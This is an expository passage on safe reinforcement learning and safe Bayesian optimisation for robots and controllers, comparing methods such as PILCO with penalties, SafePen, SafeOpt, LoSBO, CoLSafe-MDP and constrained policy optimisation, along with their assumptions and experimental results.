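Computing time also limits the method. Deisenroth, Rasmussen and Fox, in *Learning to Control a Low-Cost Manipulator using Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, needed one to three minutes of computation per policy search for a robot arm. Computing time grows with the square of the number of recorded steps and the cube of the number of state variables. Beyond 400 steps, which a cart taking fifty actions a second produces in eight seconds, they switched to a sparse approximation of the GP.

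For larger systems, researchers mostly replaced the GP with neural networks that estimate the uncertainty of their predictions. In 2016 Gal, McAllister and Rasmussen used a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights, in place of PILCO's GP to reduce computation. Another common choice is an ensemble of several networks trained on the same data, where the spread of their predictions serves as σ.

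### Penalties for obstacles

The robot arm cost about 370 dollars, had no sensors of its own, and relied on a depth camera to stack foam blocks into a tower. Without information about obstacles, PILCO could discover the table or the tower only by hitting it. Deisenroth and colleagues therefore added a smooth penalty around each block already in the tower, so that predicted states near a block lowered the expected reward.

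The arm learned to place blocks at five positions in the tower, both with and without the penalties. For each position, training was repeated from four random starts, with ten trials per start. The arm hit the tower in 75 of 200 training trials without penalties and in 7 of 200 with them. After training, the controllers that had learned with penalties also placed blocks more reliably, succeeding 70 to 97% of the time compared with 33 to 50%, because those trained without penalties often clipped the top block.

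The penalties work during training because they take the model's uncertainty into account. When the model is poor, the predicted distribution is wide and overlaps with the obstacle even if its mean passes well clear, so the search favors policies that keep a larger distance. But the penalty is added to the reward, and a high enough reward can outweigh it. Deisenroth and colleagues write that their method leaves collisions "discouraged, but not strictly excluded". The weight of the penalty also doesn't correspond to a particular probability of collision, so a designer who can accept a 10% risk per trial has no direct way to set the weight to match.

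### SafePen: a check before each trial

Polymenakos, Abate and Roberts (2017), in *Safe Policy Search Using Gaussian Process Models*, compute that probability from the same predictions. Their method, SafePen, aims at a chance constraint over the whole trial. Let S be the set of safe states and q_t the share of the predicted Gaussian at step t that lies inside S. The estimated probability that a trial of T steps is wholly safe is

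Q(θ) ≈ q₁ · q₂ · … · q_T.

The product Q is high only if every factor is very close to 1. If each of 25 steps is safe with probability 0.99, Q is only 0.78. For Q to reach 0.9, the probability per step has to be 0.9958 over 25 steps and 0.9979 over 50.

The search then maximises

J(θ) = R(θ) + ξ·Q(θ),

where R is the expected total reward and ξ sets the weight of safety. A policy can still reach a high J with a low Q if its reward is large enough. SafePen therefore calculates Q once more when the search ends and compares it with a threshold, such as 0.9. If Q is too low, the policy does not run. The learner multiplies ξ by a constant greater than one and searches again. If Q passes, the learner runs one real trial and refits the GP. If Q was also above a second, higher limit, the learner lowers ξ, so that the next search puts more weight on reward. Polymenakos and colleagues recommend starting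 with a high ξ, which gives cautious policies at first and lets performance improve as the model does.

The product also distinguishes policies that a sum would treat as equal. If one policy is certain to crash at one of 25 steps and perfectly safe at the others, and another is safe with probability 0.96 at every step, the per-step probabilities of safety add up to 24 for both, but their products are 0 and 0.36. The search may still use a different safety term from the one in the check. Polymenakos and colleagues compared four such terms in 32 runs each. SafePen found no acceptable policy in 6 runs with the sum and in 4 with the logarithm of the product. It always found one with the product or with smooth penalties like those on the robot arm.

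### Cars, rooms and a swimmer

Polymenakos and colleagues ran all of their experiments in simulation. In the main one, two cars approach a junction, and the learner controls the force on one of them. A collision means both cars are within a set distance of the junction, such as 10 metres, at the same time. Each trial lasts 25 seconds, or 50 steps, and the threshold for Q is 0.9. They compared SafePen with PILCO plus a fixed penalty in 48 runs of at most 15 trials each.

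| | SafePen | Penalty weight 1 | Penalty weight 10 | Penalty weight 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 30 | 614 | 32 | 81 |
| Trials | 526 | 720 | 720 | 720 |
| Collisions per trial | 5.7% | 85.3% | 4.4% | 11.3% |
| Average cost (lower is better) | 8.89 | 5.06 | 9.87 | 9.96 |

SafePen stayed below the 10% risk that its threshold allows, but the fixed penalty of 10 led to slightly fewer collisions per trial. SafePen had fewer collisions in total mainly because it ran fewer trials. In one of the 48 runs, it never found a policy that it could run. Its advantage is that nobody has to know the right weight beforehand. The two other fixed weights were much worse, and a designer testing them on real cars would have found this out only through collisions. Doubling the weight from 10 to 20 also increased the number of collisions, so it isn't safe to assume that a larger penalty is better.

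A smaller comparison separates the effect of the check from that of adapting the weight ξ. With a fixed weight of 5, the cars collided in 36 of 240 trials. When the learner checked each policy and could only raise the weight, there were no collisions in 138 trials. Full SafePen, which can also lower the weight, had one collision in 97 trials. The check therefore seems to account for most of the reduction in collisions. It also almost doubled the average cost. With a fixed weight of 10, there were no collisions in 240 trials here but 32 in 720 in the main comparison, so differences of a few collisions between methods mean little.

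The second task was to heat a room from 15 to 20 °C without letting the room next to it rise above 20.5 °C, although both rooms share one air supply. Each method ran for five 12-hour episodes with each of ten random seeds. Plain PILCO broke the limit in 4.5 of the 5 episodes on average. SafePen never did, and its temperature error was practically the same (0.95, compared with 0.94 for PILCO). A hand-tuned fixed penalty also prevented all violations, but its error was larger, at 1.24.

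The third was a simulated robot with two joints that swims through a thick fluid. Without limits, it often learned to bend its first joint with full force, which gave a quick burst of speed and then left it stuck. Polymenakos and colleagues limited the joint angles to prevent this and allowed a 10% risk per trial. Each trial had 25 steps, and each run had up to ten trials with a learned policy. The figures are averages over ten runs.

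| | Penalty weight 1 | Penalty weight 10 | SafePen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps beyond the limit, per run | 59.2 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| Trials with a violation, per run | 7.4 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Best return | 10.63 | 4.80 | 7.63 |

SafePen took about as much risk as it was allowed, which gave it a higher return than the cautious penalty. The number of trials with a violation per run had a standard deviation of 1.0, so some runs had two or more. A limit on the risk in each trial allows this because the risk adds up over a run.

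### Where the guarantee ends

Polymenakos and colleagues state that SafePen runs only policies that are safe "according to the current GP model". If the model is wrong, as it was for the cart's impact with the buffer, Q is wrong too.

The search makes such errors more likely to matter. Suppose it compares a hundred policies that are all truly 85% safe, and the model's estimates scatter around that figure with independent errors of about 5 percentage points. The highest estimate will be around 97%, so that policy will easily pass a 90% threshold. Model bias thus affects the safety estimate as it does the reward, because a search that maximises Q tends to pick policies whose risk the model underestimates.

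The check also needs a model, and the first data for that model come from unchecked trials. The swimmer performed ten random episodes before the ten counted in the table, and the table excludes any violations during the random episodes. The heating task used 72 hours of initial data, more than the 60 hours of protected learning that followed. On a real machine, someone would have to make these first trials safe by other means, such as a cautious hand-designed controller.

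Moment matching adds error even if the GP is right. Suppose a car has a 98% chance of stopping exactly where it should and a 2% chance of sliding 5 metres too far on ice, and there is a wall 3 metres past the intended stopping point. The overshoot has a mean of 0.1 metres and a standard deviation of 0.7 metres. A Gaussian with these values gives the car about a 1 in 60,000 chance of hitting the wall, but the true chance is 1 in 50. The Gaussian has the correct mean and variance, but it replaces two separate outcomes with a single peak near the intended stopping point.

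The error from moment matching can grow over several steps. *Safety Guarantees for Iterative Predictions with Gaussian Processes* (Polymenakos, Laurenti and colleagues, 2019) gives an example. If the state x lies between −1 and 1, the next state is x⁴ with the sign of x, and otherwise x stays where it is. A start at 0.9 leads to 0.66, then 0.19, then 0.001. If the starting state has mean 0 and variance 0.6, about 20% of starts lie outside the range and never move, but moment matching predicts that the variance shrinks almost to zero. At every step it fits a new Gaussian with the same mean, which moves some of the probability from outside the range back inside, and the next step pulls that part towards zero.

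Q multiplies the probabilities of different steps as if they were independent, but this can make it only slightly too optimistic. By Boole's inequality, 25 steps that are each safe with probability 0.99 are all safe with probability at least 0.75, compared with the product of 0.78. When the product is 0.9, the true probability is at least 0.89. The true probability can be much higher than the product if violations tend to occur together. For example, if the brakes have a 1% chance of being weak, and all 25 steps are unsafe with weak brakes and safe otherwise, the whole trial is safe with probability 0.99. All of this assumes that the individual q_t are correct.

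### The same error at every step

A GP describes many possible functions, but the real machine follows just one of them throughout the trial. PILCO's moment matching treats the uncertainty about this function as if the machine drew a new one at every step, so the q_t may also be wrong for this reason.

For example, an unknown sideways pull shifts a car by the same amount at every step, and that amount has mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. After 25 steps, the total shift has a standard deviation of 25 centimetres. If the prediction draws a new pull at every step, most of the shifts cancel and the standard deviation is only 5 centimetres. If the car is safe within 15 centimetres to either side, the prediction gives a 99.7% probability that it is safe at step 25, while the true probability is 45%.

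Hewing, Arcari and colleagues (2019), in *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, demonstrate the effect with a system whose next state is 0.95 times the current one plus an unknown constant and some noise. Without the noise, the long-run spread of the state is 20 times that of the constant. If the simulation redraws the constant at each step, the state's spread is only 3.2 times that of the constant. Ridderbusch, Ober-Blöbaum and Goulart (2022), in *The Past Does Matter*, find the same mistake in earlier work on uncertainty propagation and extend the analysis to continuous-time models.

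Deisenroth and Rasmussen acknowledge that PILCO can underestimate the model's uncertainty because it ignores correlation over time. They add that moment matching itself is usually conservative, and that the predictions in their simulations were mostly not overconfident. Polymenakos, Laurenti and colleagues, however, conclude that methods of this kind tend to underestimate uncertainty. Both can be right, since the errors partly cancel in some systems and add up in others. This is unsatisfactory for a safety check because the user cannot tell from the prediction which case applies.

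Hewing and colleagues offer three better approximations:

- **Sampling whole trajectories.** The learner draws a random next state from the GP, treats it as if it were a real measurement, updates the GP, and draws the following state. Each trajectory then follows a single consistent function. This is exact, but the computing cost grows with the cube of the number of steps.
- **Sampling approximate functions.** The learner builds a random function from a limited number of simple curves and simulates the whole trial with it. The cost grows only in proportion to the number of steps.
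- **Keeping the correlations in a linear approximation.** This needs no sampling. It was almost perfect for the unknown constant, but had large errors when the unknown quantity multiplied the state.

### Bounds that cover the approximation

These methods improve the estimate without limiting how wrong it can be. Polymenakos, Laurenti and colleagues derive such a limit. They take any predicted path and put a box of size K_t around the predicted state at each step t. The state can be outside the next box for only two reasons: it was already outside the current box, or it was inside and the GP carried it too far from some point there. If p_t bounds the probability that the state is outside box t, and s is the probability that the GP carries at least one point of the box too far, then

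p_{t+1} = s · (1 − p_t) + p_t.

The second term accounts for failures at all earlier steps. The learner starts from the known distribution of the initial state and makes each box just large enough to keep p_t below a chosen δ. At every step, the state is then inside its box with probability at least 1 − δ. If all the boxes lie within the limits, the policy passes. In the example where moment matching failed, these boxes stayed wide enough to contain the trajectories that never moved.

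Hewing and colleagues list this analysis among those that assume the steps are independent. Only the factor 1 − p_t requires that assumption. Replacing the factor with 1 gives a slightly larger bound that holds even if the steps are dependent.

The guarantee applies to each step separately. Setting δ to 0.004 is enough for a 90% guarantee over a whole trial of 25 steps, but it makes the boxes larger. In a test with the mountain car, 91.6% of 1,000 simulated trajectories stayed within bounds set to hold with 90% probability. But after only five actions, the bound on the velocity had grown from 0.02 to almost 0.6. The computation required can also grow exponentially with the number of state variables, and the largest system in the experiments had three, compared with eight for the swimmer.

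Polymenakos, Laurenti and colleagues suggest replacing SafePen's check with their bound. This would remove moment-matching errors but not model errors, because the bound relies on the real dynamics being a random draw from the fitted GP. A cart whose GP was fitted to data with no buffer contact would also pass the stricter check.

A bound on the real system has to cover both. Starting from a calibrated confidence band, *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) describes how to enclose, at each step, every next state the band allows from any state possible at the previous step. The resulting bound can become too cautious to be useful, because it allows the unknown function to change at every step and always take the most harmful value in the band. In the car-steering simulations in *Learning-Based Predictive Control Method for Vehicle Lateral Control* (2026),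 a controller that extended its predictions one step at a time soon had no permissible action left. The proposed remedy is to train GPs to predict several steps ahead directly.

In *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) avoid this excess caution by drawing N complete functions from the GP. Their controller simulates the planned actions with each function and accepts the plan only if all N trajectories stay within the limits. Each simulation keeps the same function throughout, so errors accumulate as they would on the real machine. The researchers prove that for large enough N, with probability at least 1 − δ, at least one of the functions is within a small distance ε of the true one everywhere.

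Around each simulated state they then add a margin for the remaining error ε and for the noise, which must never exceed a known bound w. If L is a Lipschitz constant of the true dynamics, the margin after k steps is proportional to

(ε + w) · (1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1)).

With L = 1.1, an error of 1 millimetre per step becomes a margin of almost 10 centimetres after 25 steps. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true trajectory stays within these margins at every step. As the machine moves, the controller discards sampled functions that the observations contradict. If a permissible plan exists at the start and each plan also ends in a suitable invariant set, the machine stays within its limits indefinitely with the same probability.

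This guarantee applies to the real system and does not require the true dynamics to be a random draw from the GP. It requires a known limit on how complex the dynamics are relative to the kernel (an RKHS norm bound), in addition to L and w. The method also needs a data set before it can begin, so the first trials are again unprotected.

The number of samples, N, is a further obstacle. For δ = 0.1, N is about 3·e^c, where c increases as ε gets smaller and depends on the data and the kernel. At c = 10 this is about 66,000 functions, and at c = 20 about 1.5 billion. Prajapat and colleagues used up to 20 million in a simulated car example. A controller that must plan many times a second cannot simulate nearly that many, which helps explain why moment matching remains in use. *Iterative Model-Learning Scheme via Gaussian Processes for Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) uses a simplified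 form of it to control chemical batch processes, citing computational efficiency.

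## Tuning controller parameters with safe Bayesian optimisation

A learner that adjusts only two or three controller parameters θ, such as the gains of a controller that an engineer has already designed, does not need a dynamics model. It can predict the performance J(θ) of a whole trial directly from θ, without predicting each step. Bayesian optimisation makes this prediction with a Gaussian process (GP). After each trial, it adds the measured performance to the data and uses the GP's mean and uncertainty to choose the next θ.

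Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) point out in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* that ordinary Bayesian optimisation often runs unstable controllers early on, because the most informative settings are usually far from those already tried. SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues introduced in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015), tries only settings that it can certify as safe beforehand.

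### How SafeOpt chooses a trial

A setting is safe if J(θ) is at least a threshold J_min. The user supplies a finite list of candidate settings, at least one setting known to be safe, and a Lipschitz constant L for J. From the GP's confidence bands, SafeOpt derives a lower bound ℓ(θ) and an upper bound u(θ) for every candidate, and it keeps the tightest bounds found so far. It then classifies the candidates:

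- A setting θ′ is certified if ℓ(θ) − L‖θ − θ′‖ ≥ J_min for some θ that was already certified.
- A certified setting could be the best if its upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound of any certified setting.
- A certified setting could enlarge the certified set if a result as high as its upper bound would certify a new candidate.

The next trial uses the setting with the widest band among those that could be the best or could enlarge the set.

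For example, suppose that the candidates for a single gain are 0.3, 0.4 and so on up to 1.0, with J_min = 0 and L = 2. After a few trials, SafeOpt has certified three of them:

| Gain | Bounds on J | Width | Could be the best? | Could enlarge the set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.50 to 0.58 | 0.08 | yes | no |
| 0.4 | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.40 | yes | yes |
| 0.5 | 0.05 to 0.48 | 0.43 | no | yes |

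The lower bounds certify gains up to 0.55, so SafeOpt cannot try 0.6 yet. It tries 0.5 next because the confidence band is widest there, even though this gain cannot be the best. If the trial raises the lower bound at 0.5 to 0.42, every gain up to 0.71 is certified as safe, and SafeOpt can try 0.6 and 0.7. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) separates the two goals by first enlarging the certified set and then searching it for the best setting.

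A policy can perform well and still be unsafe, like the one that slams the cart into a buffer. Later versions of SafeOpt therefore allow separate safety functions, each with its own GP. For the cart, one function could be the smallest distance to a buffer during a trial, which turns a limit on every time step into a limit on one number. But the guarantee applies to the underlying function without noise. If the smallest distance varies by several centimetres from trial to trial, the cart can still hit the buffer with a setting whose average margin is one centimetre.

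### What the theorem assumes

The safety proof of Sui and colleagues rests on these assumptions:

- The list of candidate settings is finite.
- There is at least one starting setting, and all starting settings are truly safe.
- J changes by at most L per unit of distance, and the user knows L.
- The RKHS norm of J, its complexity relative to the kernel, is at most B, and the user knows B.
- The noise has mean zero whatever happened before, and it never exceeds a known bound.
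- The confidence band is the GP mean plus or minus β standard deviations, with β² = 2B² + 300·γ_t·log³(t/δ). Here t is the number of trials and γ_t measures how much t measurements can reveal about J.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every setting that SafeOpt tries is then safe, however long it runs, and after a finite number of trials, the setting with the highest lower bound on J has a J within ε of the best reachable setting's. A setting is reachable if the learner could certify it as safe by repeatedly learning J to within ε at the settings already certified and using those values to certify more.

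The formula for β gives extremely wide bands. After ten trials with δ = 0.1, β is at least 171 even if γ_t is only 1. The limit on the number of trials is also impractical, as it exceeds a trillion with 1,000 reachable settings, ε = 0.1 and a noise level of 0.1.

### Thirty flights with a quadrotor

Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on synthetic functions, film ratings and recorded muscle responses of rats to spinal stimulation. Berkenkamp and colleagues then used it on a flying robot, a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0. They tuned two gains, k₁ and k₂, of the controller

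u = k₁(x − r) + k₂ẋ,

which sets the desired pitch angle u from the position x, the target position r and the velocity ẋ. In each five-second flight, the target moved by one metre. The performance measure penalised position error, motion and control effort. With 100 values for each gain, there were 10,000 candidates, some of which were certain to cause a crash. The initial gains were stable but performed poorly.

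SafeOpt ran 30 flights, or 150 seconds of evaluation, and none fell below the performance threshold. The best controller gains it found gave a fast, smooth response. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation would have started with k₁ = k₂ = 0.1, which makes the quadrotor unstable.

These flights show that the approach can work on hardware, but they did not meet the conditions of the theorem. Berkenkamp and colleagues set β to 2 and dropped the Lipschitz constant, so a setting counted as safe whenever its own lower bound was above the threshold. But they chose a short length-scale of 0.05, which makes the GP's predictions more uncertain for untried settings. "Safe" meant only that performance stayed above the threshold. They argue that this makes stability likely, since an unstable controller usually performs much worse if the trial is long enough.

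### Why it works for two gains but not for a network

SafeOpt uses very little of the data from each trial. It reduced each flight to a single number, whereas a model-based learner could have used each of the flight's 350 time steps as an example. It needed only 30 flights because the engineers had already fixed the controller's structure, and performance was a fairly smooth function of just two gains.

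This advantage disappears quickly as the number of parameters grows. With 100 values per parameter, a grid over three parameters has a million candidates, and a grid over four has 100 million. For the 305 parameters of PILCO's cart policy, it would have 10⁶¹⁰. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) puts the practical limit of such grids at about three parameters.

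Several variants avoid the grid. *Efficient sample selection for safe learning* (2022) finds the next setting by solving a series of optimisation problems, and *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* selects the most informative safe setting directly from the GP. Others search along random directions or with a swarm of candidate points. These methods reduce the computation, but the learner still has to gather the data. On the quadrotor, each gain ranged over 14 length-scales, and a flight is informative only within roughly one length-scale. Two gains give about 200 regions of that size, and ten parameters with the same range would give almost 300 billion. A neural network has thousands of weights, so a few dozen trials would leave nearly all of its settings uncertified.

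A designer can sometimes reduce the number of parameters instead. Berkenkamp and colleagues mention earlier work that tuned the weights of a cost function, then used a standard method to compute all the gains from those weights.

### A norm that nobody can look up

Of all the assumptions in the theorem, the bound B on the RKHS norm is the hardest to justify. RKHS stands for reproducing kernel Hilbert space, which is the set of functions that can be built from a given kernel. If J is a weighted sum of kernels, J(θ) = Σᵢ cᵢ·k(θ, θᵢ), its norm is given by

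‖J‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢcⱼ·k(θᵢ, θⱼ).

For example, J could be a bell curve of height 1 and width w, J(θ) = exp(−θ²/2w²), with the kernel from the earlier example and α = ℓ = 1. The norm is 1 for w = 1, where the curve is the kernel itself, 2.4 for w = 0.71, and infinite for w = 0.70. The last two curves differ by at most about 0.01, so an engineer could hardly distinguish them by experiment. On a finite list of candidates, the norm is always finite but can still be very large.

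Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that can be used to derive a numerical bound from realistic prior knowledge. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) repeat this conclusion for control engineers in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*.

The value of B matters because it directly widens the band. Newer results allow a much smaller β than the original theorem,

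β = B + (R/√λ)·√(2·ln(det(I + K/λ)/δ)),

where R bounds the noise, λ is the noise variance that the GP assumes, and K is the table of similarities between the settings tried. A function with norm 10 therefore still needs a band of more than ten standard deviations on either side. Published implementations have typically used two, three or four.

### What happens when the bound is a guess

Fiedler and colleagues measured the effect on 100 random one-parameter functions, all with norm 10. They ran each version of SafeOpt 10,000 times per function, with 20 trials per run. The versions with a value for B used the newer formula for β with δ = 0.01. The last row of the table shows results for their own algorithm, LoSBO.

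| Version | Runs that never started | Runs with a violation | Violations, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| B = 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| B = 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

With B = 2.5, 1,338 of 10,000 runs on the worst function were unsafe, although the guarantee is meant to keep the violation rate within 1% for every function. The average rate across functions was 0.859%, which is within that limit, but a user with a single machine cannot know whether it resembles the average function or the worst.

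Choosing a very large B is safe but often prevents the search from starting. Even with the correct norm, the confidence bands were so wide that almost a third of the runs never started, and doubling B raised this to two thirds. A correct norm also does not guarantee safety if the GP's length-scale is wrong. When Fiedler and colleagues made the length-scale four times too long, SafeOpt again ran unsafe settings.

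### Using only a slope limit for safety

LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation, removes the GP from the safety check. After a trial at θ with measured performance y, it certifies every θ′ for which

y − E − L‖θ − θ′‖ ≥ J_min,

where E is the largest possible measurement error. This is the rule from the wall example, with the measurement error subtracted and J_min in place of zero.

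The GP now only decides which certified setting to try next. A wrong kernel or too small a β can slow the search but cannot make it unsafe, so the user can adjust both during learning. If L and E are correct, safety is certain rather than probable. Fiedler and colleagues have no proof that LoSBO eventually explores everything it could safely reach, although it outperformed SafeOpt in their tests. Another variant, LoS-GP-UCB, searches the certified region without a grid.

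The zero violations in the table depend on information that a real user would not have, because Fiedler and colleagues computed L from the true function and added 10%. An underestimate of L would make LoSBO unsafe, as it did the learner in the wall example. They reject estimating L from trials on the machine, since those trials would already have to be safe, and suggest using physical knowledge and accurate simulations instead. L is still an improvement on the norm bound, because an engineer can at least judge whether a limit on the slope is plausible.

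Other researchers kept the norm and tried to estimate it. *PACSBO* (2024) proposed estimating it from data collected during learning. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) developed an algorithm that generates random functions consistent with the measurements so far, calculates their norms, and uses one of the largest as B. With as few as 64 random functions, they can claim with 99% confidence that B is high enough with probability 90%. They tested the algorithm in robot simulations and on a real inverted pendulum, and report better performance and safety than existing methods.

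This claim holds only if the true function's norm is drawn independently from the same distribution as the random functions' norms. But the designer chooses how to generate the random functions, including the range of their coefficients, and a wider range gives larger norms. If the true function is more irregular than the random ones, the estimate can be too low. The method therefore replaces a guess about the norm with a guess about typical functions, which is easier to inspect but no more certain.

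### When the learner has to travel

SafeOpt can switch from any certified setting to any other because the machine returns to its starting state between trials. A rover exploring rough ground has no such reset and must drive to each place it measures, so it can't use a safe place if every route there crosses dangerous ground. It can also reach a place that is safe but impossible to leave.

Safe exploration of this kind requires a new state to meet two conditions besides certification. The first is reachability, which means that some action must lead to the new state from a state already admitted. The second is returnability, which means that a sequence of actions must lead back to the admitted states through certified states only. With finitely many states, the learner can check returnability by working backwards from the admitted states. It first collects the certified states from which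 one action leads to an admitted state, then adds those from which one action leads to a state already collected, and continues until it finds no more.

Suppose a rover can drop over a ledge from cell A to cell B but cannot climb back up. From B it can drive to C, where a ramp leads to A. The learner may add B to its safe set only once it has certified C as well, even if B is flat. The resulting safe set plays the same role as an invariant set.

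A travelling learner also collects many more measurements, which makes a GP much slower to fit. Fitting a GP to n measurements requires solving a linear system with an n × n matrix, which takes on the order of n³ operations. That is about 27,000 for the quadrotor's 30 flights and 27 billion for a rover with 3,000 readings. A rover that refits the GP from scratch would have to repeat this work after each new reading.

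### CoLSafe-MDP on Martian terrain

*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) replaces the GP with a local average. In the version tested, the estimate for a cell is the mean of all readings within a distance λ. Each cell stores a running total and a count, and a new reading changes only the cells near it, so the work per reading stays constant however many readings came before.

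Their algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, first explores. Among the certified cells next to cells that might be safe, it selects the one with the widest confidence band and sends the rover there by the shortest certified route. When all bands in the certified region are narrow enough, it stops exploring and maximises reward within that region. With probability at least 1 − δ, the rover never enters an unsafe cell. Murali and colleagues call the problem a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), but their limit applies at every step rather than to an expected total.

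The guarantee assumes finitely many states, a safe starting set, a known noise level and a known Lipschitz constant L. After N readings near a cell, the error of the estimate is at most

Lλ + (σ/N)·√(1 + N)·√(2·ln(2|S|·√(1 + N)/δ)),

where σ is the noise level and |S| the number of cells. The first term never shrinks, because readings from neighbouring cells may differ systematically from the value in the cell itself. With the settings for the Mars test (L = 0.08, λ = 1, σ = 0.04, δ = 0.05 and 1,600 cells), the bound is 0.35 after one reading, 0.15 after ten and 0.10 after a hundred. It always stays above 0.08.

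Murali and colleagues compared CoLSafe-MDP with SNO-MDP, a GP-based method from 2020, on a 40 × 40 grid from a terrain model of a Martian crater region. About one in six cells were unsafe, meaning that their slope exceeded 29 degrees. The safety value is the negative tangent of the slope, so with an unavoidable error of 0.08, the rover can certify ground as safe only up to a slope of about 25 degrees.

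| | CoLSafe-MDP | SNO-MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time, exploration | 0.79 s | 10.73 s |
| Computing time, maximising reward | 35.04 s | 75.85 s |
| Safety violations | 0 | 1 |
| Mean reward of the learned policy | 0.981 | 0.567 |

The saving in computing time is clear, and it agrees with a second test on a synthetic grid, where the time for CoLSafe-MDP hardly rose between 50 and 300 iterations. The other differences are less reliable. SNO-MDP ran with a rule that stops exploration early, and with different parameters from those originally published. Murali and colleagues also report that CoLSafe-MDP certified 1,979 safe states and SNO-MDP 674, but the first figure exceeds the 1,600 cells in a 40 × 40 grid.

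The test also provides little evidence about returnability. The rover could stay where it was or move up, down, left or right, so it could undo every move and return from any cell it could reach from safe ground. The condition would have mattered if the terrain had included a ledge or a slippery slope.

Murali and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs more measurements than GP-based ones. This trade-off is worthwhile if the onboard computer is the bottleneck, but if driving is slow or wears out the wheels, saving ten seconds of computation does not make up for many extra trips.

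The most restrictive assumption is that the rover's position after each action can be predicted exactly, so it only has to learn which cells are safe. For the cart, the effect of a force on the next state is unknown. The cart's state is also continuous, and dividing each of its four variables into 100 values would give 100 million states.

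## Policy gradients with a limit on average cost

SafeOpt can tune a few gains, and CoLSafe-MDP needs a finite list of states, but many robots' policies are neural networks with thousands of weights. Model-free policy search can train such networks because it only has to make the actions that preceded high reward more likely. To add safety, researchers usually state the task as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), with a limit d on the expected total cost of a trial. The learner must then estimate its policies' costs from its own trials.

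### A price that rises after the damage

Lagrangian methods subtract the cost from the reward at a price λ, called the multiplier. The learner maximises

J(θ) − λ·(J_C(θ) − d),

where J(θ) is the expected total reward and J_C(θ) the expected total cost. After each batch of trials, it also adjusts the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + α·(measured cost − d)),

where α is a learning rate. The price rises as long as the policy costs too much and falls when it costs less than the limit allows.

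Limiting the average cost spares the designer from guessing a penalty weight, which can be hard. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", to run in a wide circle while staying inside a strip narrower than the circle. With a fixed penalty weight of 1, the ant incurred very high costs, and with a fixed weight of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

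The drawback is that λ starts at zero and rises only when the measured cost exceeds the limit. In the Lagrangian version of the ant experiment, α was 0.01, the limit was 10, and each update used 200 trials of 500 steps. If a new way of moving raised the average cost to 30, each update would add 0.2 to λ. If λ had to reach 3 to bring the cost back to the limit, that would take 15 updates, or 3,000 trials, most of them probably over the limit. Something similar happened in the experiment. The ant stayed roughly within its limit until it learned to run at around iteration 350, after about 35 million steps, and then its cost rose sharply.

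Starting with a large λ does not solve this problem. When Achiam and colleagues set λ to 1,000 at the start of two simpler tasks, the policies met the limit but could earn much less reward. They add that λ would eventually fall, and the robot could then learn a new behaviour that requires a larger λ before λ had risen enough.

The multiplier λ also tends to overshoot. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that λ adds up past excesses, which control engineers call integral control. It therefore keeps rising until the cost is back at the limit, and by then the penalty is too high and the learner becomes overcautious. The cost then drops below the limit, λ slowly falls, and the cycle can begin again, with λ a quarter of a cycle behind the cost. Convergence proofs require λ to change more slowly than the policy,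 which makes the delay worse.

Stooke and colleagues add two terms to the multiplier λ, one proportional to the current excess over the limit and one proportional to the latest change in cost. The second term can raise λ while the cost is still climbing towards the limit. On a benchmark task where the standard method oscillated throughout training, these terms damped the oscillations and greatly reduced violations. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* addresses the same problem in methods that learn a separate multiplier for each state. It trains the multiplier network by regression and reports fewer violations during training than with the usual update. Both changes make the multiplier respond better, but the learner still has to cause some cost before it can measure any.

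### Checking each update in advance

Achiam and colleagues designed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) to keep every policy close to the limit, and not only the last one. Before each update, CPO uses the latest batch of trials to estimate what a candidate policy would cost. The estimate relies on the cost advantage A_C(s, a), which is how much more future cost to expect after action a in state s than after the current policy's usual choice. Future costs are discounted, so a cost t steps ahead counts only γᵗ as much as an immediate one. With γ = 0.99, a cost 100 steps ahead has about a third of its full weight. The estimated cost of the candidate is

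J_C(π_k) + E[A_C(s, a)]/(1 − γ),

where the average runs over states from the current policy's trials and actions from the candidate.

This estimate ignores that the candidate will visit different states. A cart policy that brakes slightly later may cross a line that the current policy never reached, so the batch contains no data from beyond it. CPO therefore considers only candidates in a trust region, meaning that their action probabilities differ from the current policy's by an average Kullback-Leibler divergence of at most δ. For a policy that adds Gaussian randomness of fixed size to its actions, δ = 0.01 corresponds to shifting the average action by 0.14 standard deviations.

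CPO picks the policy with the highest estimated reward among those in the trust region whose estimated cost is at most d. If no policy in the region meets that limit, it takes a recovery step that only reduces cost. It calculates a new multiplier for every update, so there is no delay while λ builds up.

### A bound above the worst possible cost

Achiam and colleagues prove that if an update meets these conditions exactly, the cost of the new policy is at most

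d + √(2δ)·γ·ε/(1 − γ)².

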